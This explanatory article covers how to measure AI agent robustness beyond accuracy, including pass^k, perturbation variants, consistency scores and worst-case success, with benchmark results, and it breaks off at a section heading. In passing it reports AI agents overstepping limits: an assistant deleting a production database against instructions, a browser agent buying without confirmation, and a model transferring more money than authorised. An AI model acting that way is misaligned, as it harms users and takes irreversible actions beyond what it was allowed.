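# Metrics for reporting agent robustness alongside accuracy

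## What a single accuracy score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. That software, called the scaffold or harness, presents the tools to the model, keeps track of the context, executes each tool call the model requests and returns the result, until the model stops or reaches a limit. A tool can be a web search, a code interpreter, a database query or a command that issues a refund. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect how many tasks an agent solves. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a pairing of model and scaffold, and reports that the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of 500 programming tasks on average in one scaffold and 34.9% of the same tasks in another.

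Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and usually publish only each agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it completed. Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. A robust agent keeps succeeding when it repeats a task and when irrelevant details change, such as a customer's wording or the order of fields in a database reply. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a benchmark of professional work, first on the original tasks and then with one of the agent's inputs altered. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original tasks, but on the altered tasks Hunyuan-3-High scored 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 36.4.

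### Tasks, checks and trials

A benchmark task consists of a goal, a setting to work in, and a check that a program can run. A typical example is τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. A second language model plays the customer, with a persona and an aim, such as moving a flight to an earlier departure. The agent gets tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a set of policy rules. When the conversation ends, the checker compares the database with the correct final state, and the agent succeeds only if they match.

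The agent's own account of what it did does not count toward its score. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 tasks in the Devstral-2 comparison, uses reported bugs from open-source software and checks the agent's fix by running the project's tests.

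Automatic checks are sometimes wrong. An audit of τ-bench found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Anthropic describes a booking task in the benchmark's successor that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Every metric inherits these mistakes because it is calculated from the checker's verdicts.

A trial is one complete run of an agent on one task, scored 1 for success or 0 for failure. Two trials of the same agent on the same task can end differently, partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each next word. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation, because the servers that run large models process requests in changing batches and round their arithmetic differently from one time to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues found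 that trials of the same task diverge early, often within the first few percent of the text, and that these small differences grow into different strategies.

An agent's benchmark score can vary between identical runs. One study ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A claimed improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance if it rests on one run of each agent.

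### Why the question became pressing

Most published results rest on one run. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards, and say that researchers too rarely report how many runs they made. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, also calls the practice common, and its own repeated runs show how much scores can vary. On one expense-reimbursement task, which gives partial credit, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt and 0.10 on its third. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office email work, compares eight configurations on one recorded run each, and its appendix states that it has no figures for variation between runs. *APEX-Agents* (2026), the source of the professional tasks on which Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max tied, is one exception. It runs each agent eight times on each of 480 tasks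 and reports both the average and the share of tasks on which all eight trials succeed (pass^k, with k = 8).

A noisy average was a tolerable summary when systems only answered questions, but agents also take actions. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, ranks these actions by how easy they are to undo, from read-only queries to database writes, software deployments and payments. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), a Princeton study that scores agents on consistency and robustness separately from accuracy, describes two failures reported in the press. An assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A failed trial mostly wastes time if a person reviews the agent's output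 before it takes effect, but without that review, the failure directly affects someone's account.

### Perturbations and variants

A perturbation is a controlled change to a task's instructions, environment or tools that leaves the task solvable and its goal the same. Each perturbed version of a task is called a variant. Three kinds of perturbation are common, and Rabanser and colleagues give usable examples of each.

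Rewording changes how a request is phrased but not its content. For example, a customer might ask for a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on May 20th, leaving after 11 AM, with three checked bags and no insurance. The correct booking is the same if she instead says that she is flying out of New York to Seattle on May 20th, just one way, that economy is fine, that she is not a morning person so nothing before 11, that she has three bags, and that the agent can skip the add-ons.

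Changes to tool fields alter the format of the information but not its content. For example, a flight database might return "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number" and "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", perhaps in a different order or inside an extra layer of brackets. Companies make changes like this when they update their software.

To test tool faults, the Princeton experiments use a wrapper around the tools that makes one call in five fail, most often with a simulated timeout, meaning that no answer arrives within the time allowed. According to the published pseudocode, the wrapper then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success, before it passes any error to the agent. The agent would meet a lasting failure in only about 2 calls out of 100 (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the name of a perturbation is a weak guide to its severity.

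Each variant needs checking to confirm that the task is still solvable, because a drop in accuracy on a task that no agent could complete is not evidence of poor robustness. Xu and colleagues have one language model propose an edit to a single input and a second model check that nothing else changed, the goal is the same, at least one route to success remains and the task still runs. They discard and regenerate any variant that fails a check.

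Some of their edits are nevertheless borderline perturbations, because they delete or falsify information. In a task about a corporate acquisition, the edit removes a figure needed for the calculation. The right answer is still 5,871.6 million dollars, but the agent can now reach it only by asking the user for the missing number. The edit counts as a perturbation because the task is still solvable and the goal is unchanged. A failure on it may mean that the agent guessed when it should have asked, which is a different weakness from failing when a word is replaced with a synonym. An average over both kinds of edit mixes the two weaknesses.

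### The table of results

Suppose an agent runs several times on every task under every condition. The conditions are a clean one, with no perturbation, and one for each perturbation. Let y(i, c, r) be 1 if the agent succeeds on task i under condition c in run r, and 0 if it fails. Ten tasks under three conditions, with five runs of each combination, give a three-way table of 150 ones and zeros. Success-based robustness metrics are different ways to summarize such a table in a few numbers.

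Clean accuracy uses one slice. With N tasks and K runs,

clean accuracy = (1 / NK) × Σᵢ Σᵣ y(i, clean, r).

With the usual single run, that slice shrinks to ten of the 150 entries. Perturbed accuracy is the same average over the variants.

Benchmark designers rarely lay results out with all three indices. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, come close, with an index for the setting (retail, say, or healthcare), one for the task and one for the run, though none for the perturbation. Their main result is worth having early. Let each task have a true success probability p for the agent in question, and let τ² be the variance of p from task to task. If the benchmark's tasks are a random draw from some larger pool, the variance of the average score, as an estimate for the whole pool, is

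(τ² + E[p(1 − p)] / K) / N,

where E[p(1 − p)] is the average over the pool. More runs shrink only the part that K divides. A thousand runs on ten tasks would settle how the agent does on those ten tasks and leave a good deal of doubt about the eleventh. The same caution presumably applies to conditions: many runs under one rewording reveal little about the next.

Three different things can go wrong with an agent, and a single accuracy figure blurs them together.

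Run-to-run variation is the change in an agent's results across runs r, with the task and the condition held fixed. Princeton CITP's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted to the American standards institute by members of the group behind the reliability study, explains that accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks from one that fails on different tasks each time. The difference matters because an operator can send the fixed set to a human, but can't do the same when the failures change from run to run. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, a 2026 study of agents that work on websites, found that two runs of one agent could have nearly the same total score but disagree on a meaningful fraction of the individual tasks.

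Sensitivity to perturbation is how an agent's results change as c varies and the task stays fixed. Separating it from run-to-run variation takes repeated trials. An agent that solves a task four times in five, however the customer phrases it, will still pass the clean version and fail the reworded one in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2) by chance. Xu and colleagues ran 300 perturbed episodes per model and benchmark, which works out to one for each variant (25 tasks, 12 kinds of edit). They argue that any difference within a pair comes from the perturbed input because nothing else in the task differs, but this is too strong a claim for a single pair. Averages over many pairs are safer because chance flips in opposite directions offset each other.

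The table does not show how severe each failure was. An agent that stops and asks for help scores 0, and so does an agent that cancels the wrong passenger's booking. An agent that skips the identity check but then makes the correct change scores 1, because the database ends in the right state. Reporting severity requires a second table of the same shape that marks each trial in which the agent broke a rule or caused harm.

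### Agents A and B

Two invented agents make the metrics easy to compare. Both face ten tasks under three conditions: clean, reworded instructions and tool faults.

Agent A gets the same result every time it repeats a task under the same conditions. On the clean tasks, it solves numbers 1 to 7 and fails 8 to 10. Under rewording, it also fails task 7. Under tool faults, it fails task 6 instead and still solves task 7. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8 when clean, 0.7 under rewording and 0.6 under tool faults, and every trial is independent of the others. The table gives each agent's chance of success.

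| Task | A, clean | A, reworded | A, tool faults | B, clean | B, reworded | B, tool faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 8–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

B has higher clean accuracy than A (0.80 versus 0.70) and higher perturbed accuracy averaged over the two perturbations (0.65 versus 0.60).

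These are B's long-run averages, and a single run of ten tasks can differ considerably from them. B will solve six or fewer clean tasks in about 12% of runs, which puts it behind A, and exactly seven in another 20%, which ties them. Averaging over repeated runs would make B's score more stable but wouldn't change A's, which is 0.70 every time.

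## Success on every one of k repeated trials

Agent B leads agent A on clean accuracy, 0.80 to 0.70, yet B fails any given task about one time in five, however often it has solved that task before. Two metrics built on repeated trials bring this out. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k trials on a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that all k trials succeed, again averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its trials are independent, then for that task

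pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With k = 1 both are ordinary accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, and pass^k falls or stays level.

Code generation researchers adopted pass@k first. It suits their work because a program can generate ten candidate solutions, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where an agent has to reach the right outcome every time. The best of the twelve models they tested, gpt-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, but its pass^8 in retail was under 25%. Newer models show the same kind of drop.

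Repeated trials of a τ-bench task start from the same database, but the simulated customer runs at temperature 1.0, so its messages change from one trial to the next. The agent runs at temperature zero. A low pass^k on this benchmark therefore reflects both run-to-run variation and some sensitivity to wording.

### Estimating both metrics from n trials

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n trials on a task. Yao and colleagues estimate the two metrics for that task as

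pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. The first formula is the share of all possible selections of k trials that contain only successes. Each selection has a chance of exactly p^k of being all successes, so the estimate is right on average (statisticians call it unbiased).

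A simpler plug-in estimate raises the observed success rate to the kth power, (c/n)^k. With 6 successes in 8 trials and k = 4, the unbiased formula gives 15/70, or 0.214, and the plug-in estimate gives 0.75^4, or 0.316. The plug-in estimate is higher because it effectively draws trials with replacement, so the same successful trial can count several times.

That single result does not show which estimate is wrong, since 0.316 is correct if the agent's true p on the task is 0.75. Over many experiments, however, the plug-in is too high on average. This happens because c varies, and when c/n is raised to a power, high results raise the average more than low results lower it. For k = 2, the plug-in averages p² + p(1 − p)/n instead of p². For k = 4, n = 8 and p = 0.75, it averages 0.393, while the unbiased formula averages the true value, 0.316.

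The unbiased estimate is still very noisy on a single task. Milletarì and Kundu derive its exact variance:

Σ (r = 1 to k) of [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)).

The fraction in brackets is the chance that two random selections of k trials have r trials in common. At p = 0.75 and k = 4, the standard error for one task is about 0.29 with 8 trials and 0.17 with 20. Since p is unknown in practice, analysts use c/n instead, which works poorly at the extremes. A task with 8 successes in 8 trials gets a standard error of zero, although an agent with p = 0.9 succeeds on all 8 trials 43% of the time.

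The unbiased formula also needs k to be no larger than n. The plug-in estimate has no such limit, so it can give a figure for pass^20 from five trials. However, a task with five successes in five trials then scores 1 for every k.

### Why pass^k depends on the spread of successes

Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different pass^k. Let pᵢ be an agent's success probability on task i and μ the average over tasks. The curve x^k bends upward, so it never falls below its tangent line at μ:

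pᵢ^k ≥ μ^k + k μ^(k−1) (pᵢ − μ).

When we average both sides over the tasks, the last term vanishes because the differences from the average sum to zero. The mean of pᵢ^k is therefore at least μ^k, and for k above 1 the two are equal only if every task has the same p. Since pᵢ^k cannot exceed pᵢ, pass^k is at most μ, and for k above 1 it equals μ only if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task. For k = 2, pass^2 equals μ² plus the variance of p across tasks.

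Agent A sits at the ceiling and agent B at the floor.

| Condition | A: accuracy | A: pass@3 | A: pass^3 | B: accuracy | B: pass@3 | B: pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.992 | 0.512 |
| Reworded | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.973 | 0.343 |
| Tool faults | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.936 | 0.216 |

On clean tasks, B leads by 10 points on accuracy but trails by 19 points on pass^3. It already trails at k = 2, with 0.64 against 0.70. If B had reached 80% by always solving eight tasks and always failing two, its pass^3 would have been 0.80.

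If gpt-4o's chance of success had been 61.2% on every retail task in τ-bench, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Its actual pass^8 was a little under 25%, which means that it solved a sizeable group of tasks nearly every time and the rest only sometimes or almost never.

B can be the better choice despite its low pass^3. If 1,000 customers send requests spread evenly over the ten clean tasks, A fails about 300 of them and B about 200, so a company that lets the agent answer everything alone should prefer B. A is better if the company can send tasks 8 to 10 to its staff, because A completes all the other tasks.

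### Four current models on banking tasks

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts per task. Half the tasks are single assignments. In the other half, the agent works with a simulated bank employee who supplies information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions partway through. An attempt counts as a full pass only if it meets every grading requirement. In the table, pass@8 is the share of tasks that the model passed at least once.

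| Tasks | Model | Full-pass rate | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 24.4% | 12.9% | 0% | 76% |
| Single | Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 32.7% | 27.2% | 24% | 68% |
| Single | Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 16.4% | 6.0% | 4% | 80% |
| Single | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 44.1% | 35.8% | 32% | 80% |
| Multi-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 20.3% | 10.2% | 4% | 76% |
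| Multi-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 29.6% | 15.5% | 8% | 72% |
| Multi-turn | Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% | 88% |
| Multi-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 36.3% | 28.6% | 20% | 56% |

Opus and Gemini are 3.5 points apart on the single assignments and 24 points apart on pass^8. Opus passed six of the 25 tasks in all eight attempts. Gemini passed no task in all eight, because its successes were spread over 19 tasks that it also failed at least once.

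The multi-turn tasks are a real example of the reversal between A and B. Opus has the highest full-pass rate, 1.5 points above Sol's, but its pass^8 is 8%, compared with Sol's 20%. Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but passed none of them on every trial. Sol failed 11 of the tasks on every trial.

These rankings are uncertain because the benchmark has only 25 tasks. One task moves pass^8 by four percentage points, and a score of zero out of 25 is compatible with a true share of up to about 11% in a larger pool of similar tasks. Rupawalla's 95% interval for Opus's full-pass rate on single assignments is 26.5% to 58.0%, and his comparisons of the multi-turn scores were inconclusive.

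Grading errors also affect pass^k more than accuracy, since one wrong "fail" among eight attempts removes the task's whole contribution to pass^8. Bank-World uses a language model for part of its grading. When a second model graded the same attempts, the two disagreed about full success on 2.2% of the single-assignment ones. If the disagreements were random, about 16% of tasks would have at least one among their eight attempts. They probably cluster on a few ambiguous tasks, which would make the share smaller.

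### The same task again, or another task of the same type

Repeating one task shows whether an agent is erratic, but an operator often wants to know whether the agent can take over all the tasks of one type, such as password resets or catalogue orders. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) measures this on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests. Its benchmark has 33 types of task with ten instances each. The instances of a type share an operation but differ in the records and field values. The agent ran once on each instance, and the researchers computed the probability that it succeeds on all k instances drawn from a type.

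A command-line agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of instances but handled all ten instances for only 40.6% of task types. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 73.3% and 9.1%, so the two models differed by about five points on the first measure and more than 30 on the second. The command-line agents got all ten instances right for 69.4% of the catalogue-request types, 55.0% of the form-creation types, and none of the types that required reading or computing a value shown on screen.

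Bechard and colleagues state that this metric is not τ-bench's pass^k, and the difference can be large. Suppose a task type has ten instances, and the agent always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth. Repeating each instance ten times gives a pass^10 of 0.9, but the chance of solving all ten instances is zero. In general, that chance is the product of the ten success probabilities, which is at most their average raised to the tenth power. Pass^10 on repeated trials is at least that average raised to the tenth power, so the instance version is always at least as strict.

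It can also reverse the ranking of A and B. If their ten clean tasks were ten instances of one type, A would have no chance of completing all ten, because it always fails three of them. B's chance would be 0.8^10, or about 11%.

When an agent run once per instance fails one instance in ten, that instance may be harder than the others, or the agent may have been unlucky. More runs of each instance would settle which, but a single pass over all the models, agent designs and platforms in the study cost about $8,650, and ten passes would have cost about $86,500. The instance figures required no spending beyond the first pass. Neither repeating an instance nor running different instances tests deliberate changes to a task's wording or tools, which worst-case success covers.

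### Scores for consistency alone

Pass^k falls both when an agent is inconsistent and when it is bad at the tasks. To measure only the inconsistency, *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) divides pass^k by pass@1, with k = 3. The benchmark adapts the successor of τ-bench to five languages, including Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino.

If an agent succeeds on one trial of a randomly chosen task, the ratio is the probability that it also succeeds on all of the next k − 1 trials of that task. It is 1 for agent A and 0.64 for agent B on clean tasks. It would also be 1 for an agent that solved only one task in ten but solved it every time, and it is undefined for an agent that never succeeds.

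When the conversation, tool descriptions, policies and data were all in the target language, Kimi-K2.5 had the highest pass@1 of three models (0.61) but the lowest ratio (0.59). Qwen3-235B had the highest ratio (0.63) despite having the lowest accuracy. The ratios differ by at most 0.04 and come from three trials per task, so they are weak evidence that the models differ in consistency. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a high ratio does not indicate high task quality.

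Outcome consistency measures how reliably an agent gets the same result on repeated trials, whether that result is success or failure. Each task is scored (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of success on that task, and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a single trial, p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by that peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails.

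An agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. Agent A scores 1 in all three conditions, while agent B scores 0.36 on clean tasks, 0.16 under rewording and 0.04 under tool faults. B succeeds 70% of the time under rewording, but an agent that solved each task 30% of the time would also score 0.16, so the score cannot be interpreted without accuracy.

Its usual estimate is biased upward, like the plug-in estimate of pass^k. Using the observed rate c/n in place of p adds 4p(1 − p)/n on average. With five runs, the expected score of a coin-flip agent is 0.2 instead of 0, and B's on clean tasks is about 0.49 instead of 0.36. A's score has no such error, so the bias makes the gap between a steady agent and an erratic one look smaller than it is. Doubling the share of all pairs of runs on a task that have the same result, then subtracting 1, gives an unbiased estimate. This estimate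 can be negative for a single task, and the negative values are needed to keep the average unbiased.

### Choosing k and n

k should be the number of times the agent must get the same task right in actual use with nobody checking. If a firm lets an agent run the same export every month without review, k = 12 covers a year, and an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 54% chance of getting all 12 right. For a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, an agent needs a per-trial success rate p of about 0.987.

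A very large k is uninformative about most agents because pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails, so agents ranging from hopeless to very good get similar scores. Reporting pass^k at several values of k, such as the 1, 2, 4 and 8 used in Bank-World, shows where an agent's score drops sharply.

The number of trials n must be at least k. Beyond that, evaluators must choose between running more trials on each task and including more tasks. Yao and colleagues chose a small set of carefully made tasks with several trials each. Milletarì and Kundu show that using few tasks leaves more uncertainty about performance on other tasks. In a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error of the mean accuracy was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 0.025, about a third of the true uncertainty. Run-to-run variation accounted for about 7% of the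 variance, and the rest came from having just 20 tasks.

The same reasoning applies to pass^k. Suppose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in that simulation, and there is money for 800 trials. Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula then gives these standard errors for pass^4, whose true value is 0.20:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error of pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0.028 |
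| 100 | 8 | 0.032 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.046 |

When new tasks are easy to add, the best design uses as many tasks as possible and few trials beyond k. Adding tasks is often difficult, though. If the benchmark is fixed, running more trials is the only way to reduce noise, and it reduces the uncertainty about those particular tasks.

All of this assumes that trials are independent and that the agent and its settings stay the same throughout. Rupawalla states this condition for reading his own figures as probabilities. An agent that keeps notes between trials violates it. In a separate experiment, Bechard and colleagues let an agent save working procedures as it worked through the ServiceNow tasks, and its success rate rose by 3.4 points. For such an agent, eight trials in a row measure learning as well as reliability.

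### When retrying is good enough

Users can often retry a failed request, in which case pass^k seems too harsh and pass@k fairer. On clean tasks, B has a 0.992 probability of succeeding at least once in three tries, and it needs 1.25 tries on average to succeed. Retrying doesn't help A, which fails the same tasks each time.

The objection holds when someone can tell that an attempt failed and the failed attempt has no lasting effects. Coding with a good test suite meets both conditions. Customer service mostly does not. Yao and colleagues excluded agent methods that reflect on a failure and try again, because a real agent gets only one chance to serve the user.

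Bank-World shows how a failure can go unnoticed. In one task, the agent has to credit a merchant for two returns and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the models deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again. In 23 of those attempts, the merchant ended up $344.20 short, and only redoing the arithmetic would reveal the error. In another task, Gemini transferred $51,800 when the bank had authorised $43,650, and a second attempt at the task would not recover the money.

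Some retries are harmless. Bechard and colleagues audited their command-line agents' requests and found that on 61.8% of tasks the agent sent two or more changes to the same address, often because the platform had refused an earlier one. But only 2 of 200 form-creation tasks ended with a duplicate record. The platform's refusals gave the agent the signal it needed to retry safely. However, the automatic check scored one of the two duplicates as a success, so a user relying on that check would have missed it.

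The value of an improvement can depend on whether the user can retry. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks in five fields. Accuracy rose by 3.9 to 14.5 points across the fields, and pass^k also rose. The two versions were statistically indistinguishable on pass@5 and pass@20, which count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. A user who can reliably check answers and has time to retry would get a correct answer sooner, while a user who has to act on the first answer would get up to one more correct answer in every seven requests.

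## Worst case over variants of the same task

Pass^k requires an agent to succeed every time it repeats an unchanged task. Worst-case success applies the same requirement to perturbed versions of a task. Each task's score is the agent's lowest result on any variant, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. Researchers developed the idea for models that write code, since code can be checked by running it.

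### ReCode's three metrics

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) altered the prompts of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, in ways that should make no difference to a programmer. It added typos and synonyms to a function's description, changed the function's name from find_char_long to findCharLong, replaced a for loop with an equivalent while loop and inserted blank lines. Many of these alterations involve random choices, such as which letters to mistype, so *ReCode* generated s versions of each prompt for each type of alteration.

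Robust pass is the share of problems that the model solves in all s versions. Robust drop is clean accuracy minus robust pass, divided by clean accuracy. Robust relative is the share of problems that the model solved in their original form but failed in at least one version, or failed originally but solved in at least one version.

The table gives the results for CodeGen-16B-mono, a large code model of the time, on HumanEval with s = 5. Clean accuracy is higher in the last two rows because those prompts include the first half of a correct solution.

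| Altered part of the prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust pass | Robust drop | Robust relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.305 | 0.128 | 58.0% | 35.4% |
| Function name | 0.305 | 0.213 | 30.0% | 19.5% |
| Code syntax | 0.549 | 0.159 | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Code format | 0.549 | 0.354 | 35.6% | 25.0% |

HumanEval has 164 problems. The model solved 50 of them from the original description and 21 from every altered description, so the robust drop is 29/50, or 58%. Altering the description changed whether its answer was correct on 58 problems. At least 29 of those went from right to wrong, and the others went from wrong to right under some altered description.

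Robust relative can make a weak model look more robust than it is. Of the nine models in the study, GPT-J had the lowest score for altered descriptions (11.0%), but it solved only 12.2% of the problems to begin with, so it had few correct answers to lose.

The scores in the table come from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word, so there is one answer for each prompt. Wang and colleagues also define robust pass for n randomly sampled answers per version. They group the first answers to all versions, then the second answers, and so on, and count the groups in which every answer is correct. They then apply the usual pass@k estimator to groups instead of single answers. The grouping is arbitrary, since the third answer to one version has no special connection with the third answer to another. For k = 1, multiplying the versions' success rates estimates the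 same quantity with less noise, because the product uses every possible combination of answers.

### Why scores fall as s grows

Wang and colleagues recommend testing five versions (s = 5) as a good balance between the amount of testing and the strength of the test. When they measured CodeGen-16B-mono with s from 1 to 10, its losses grew with s and then began to level off, while the amount of testing rose in proportion to s.

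Robust pass can only fall or stay level as s grows, just as pass^k does as k grows. If each version has an independent 10% chance of breaking a problem that the model can otherwise solve, the model solves every version of 59% of such problems at s = 5, 35% at s = 10 and 12% at s = 20. The curve levels off when the only problems still passing are ones that this type of alteration cannot break. Robust pass at s = 5 is therefore not comparable with robust pass at s = 10.

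The number of versions can be larger than s because each score in the table combines all the types of alteration that affect the same part of the prompt. There are ten types for the description, so a problem counts only if the model solves all 50 altered prompts. There are six for the function name, which makes 30 prompts. Part of the gap between 0.128 and 0.213 may come from the extra 20 prompts.

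A worst-case score is also sensitive to faulty variants. Five annotators compared 150 altered prompts with their originals, and a majority judged the meaning exactly the same for 90% of the pairs. One synonym version replaces "string" with "chain" and asks for words "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". If one variant in ten is faulty, an average changes little, but under a worst-case score a single failure makes the whole problem count as failed. If the faulty variants fall at random, 41% of problems have at least one among five versions. They probably cluster in a few types of alteration, which would make the share smaller.

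### Later use on code

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended the metrics to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They also replaced HumanEval's roughly seven tests per problem with more than 700. They kept s = 5 but added a more lenient score, which counts a problem as solved if the model solves at least three of its five versions.

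The two rules can give very different scores. With altered descriptions in Java, Magicoder-7B fell from a clean accuracy of 0.63 to 0.42 under the five-of-five rule and 0.56 under the three-of-five rule. A Qwen code model fell from 0.55 to 0.27 and 0.47, respectively. After changes to code format in Java, the Qwen model's three-of-five score was 0.81, higher than its clean accuracy of 0.77. This is possible because a model can fail two of the five versions and still pass. A model with an 80% chance of success on every version solves at least three of five 94% of the time.

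Some of the alterations produce five identical prompts, for example when they change a one-word function name. Rabbi and colleagues say that the duplicates do not affect their robustness results, but also that their sampling settings still produce different answers to identical prompts. Duplicates would be harmless in an average, but a worst-case score counts a task as solved only if all five answers are right. A model that gets each of five trials right with probability 0.9 gets all five right only 59% of the time, so its robust drop would be 34% even though the prompts were all the same.

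*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch et al., 2025) applies the idea to a system closer to an agent. The system translates C code into Rust, compiles the result, compares the two programs on random inputs, and sends any errors back to the model for another attempt. The researchers altered 50 C files in 51 ways that preserve their behaviour. They drew 10,000 random sets of 20 alterations and computed the minimum, average and maximum pass@5 over each set.

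The average was about the same as for unaltered files, but the minimum and maximum were far apart. The low minimum therefore reflects chance and particular combinations of file and alteration. Weiss and colleagues consider the minimum appropriate when nobody can check the output. Their system can check its output, so it can translate several altered copies of a file and keep one that works. This raised success by up to 9% over runs on the unaltered file.

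Studies of full agents have used averages. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code around software bugs, for example by swapping the branches of an if statement or inserting code that never runs, and then had agents fix the bugs. They report the average loss in success over the rewritten versions. Xu and colleagues average over 12 kinds of edit, with one perturbed episode for each. Taking the minimum of those 12 outcomes would be a mistake, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and is unaffected by the edits would pass all 12 on only 7% of tasks.

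A worst case also requires results for every variant, because a missing one could have been the worst. Xu and colleagues report results for only 25 of the 79 tasks in Toolathlon, their second benchmark, because the others did not finish the clean run and all 12 edits within the computing budget. The 25 that finished may not be typical of the benchmark.

### Three readings of "worst case"

Let p(i, c) be an agent's probability of success on task i under condition c. "Worst case" can mean at least three quantities, and they rank agents A and B differently over the clean, reworded and tool-fault conditions.

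| Quantity | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | (1/N) Σᵢ Π_c p(i, c) | 0.50 | 0.336 |
| Worst rate | (1/N) Σᵢ min_c p(i, c) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Worst condition | min_c (1/N) Σᵢ p(i, c) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

ReCode measures the worst outcome. The agent runs once under each condition, and the task counts only if every run succeeds. Agent A always succeeds on tasks 1 to 5 and fails each of the others under at least one condition, so it scores 0.50. Agent B's chance of succeeding under all three conditions is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.336, on every task.

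The worst rate is the agent's success probability under whichever condition is hardest for that task. A still scores 0.50. B's hardest condition is always tool faults, where it succeeds 60% of the time. A leads B by 16 points on the worst outcome and trails it by 10 points on the worst rate.

Worst-condition accuracy is an agent's lowest accuracy under any single condition. The agents tie at 0.60, but A has a weakness that this metric doesn't capture. A loses task 7 under rewording and task 6 under tool faults, so each condition shows only one lost task even though two are vulnerable.

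The worst outcome is never higher than the worst rate, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed the smallest of them. The worst rate is in turn never higher than the worst condition, because the hardest condition can differ from task to task.

The worst outcome is the right measure when the same request will arrive in every form and must work each time. The worst rate applies to a customer stuck with the least favourable form, such as a supplier whose system always returns data in an awkward layout. The worst condition is useful for planning around a known event, such as a day when the tools are unreliable for everyone.

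### Chance alone lowers a minimum

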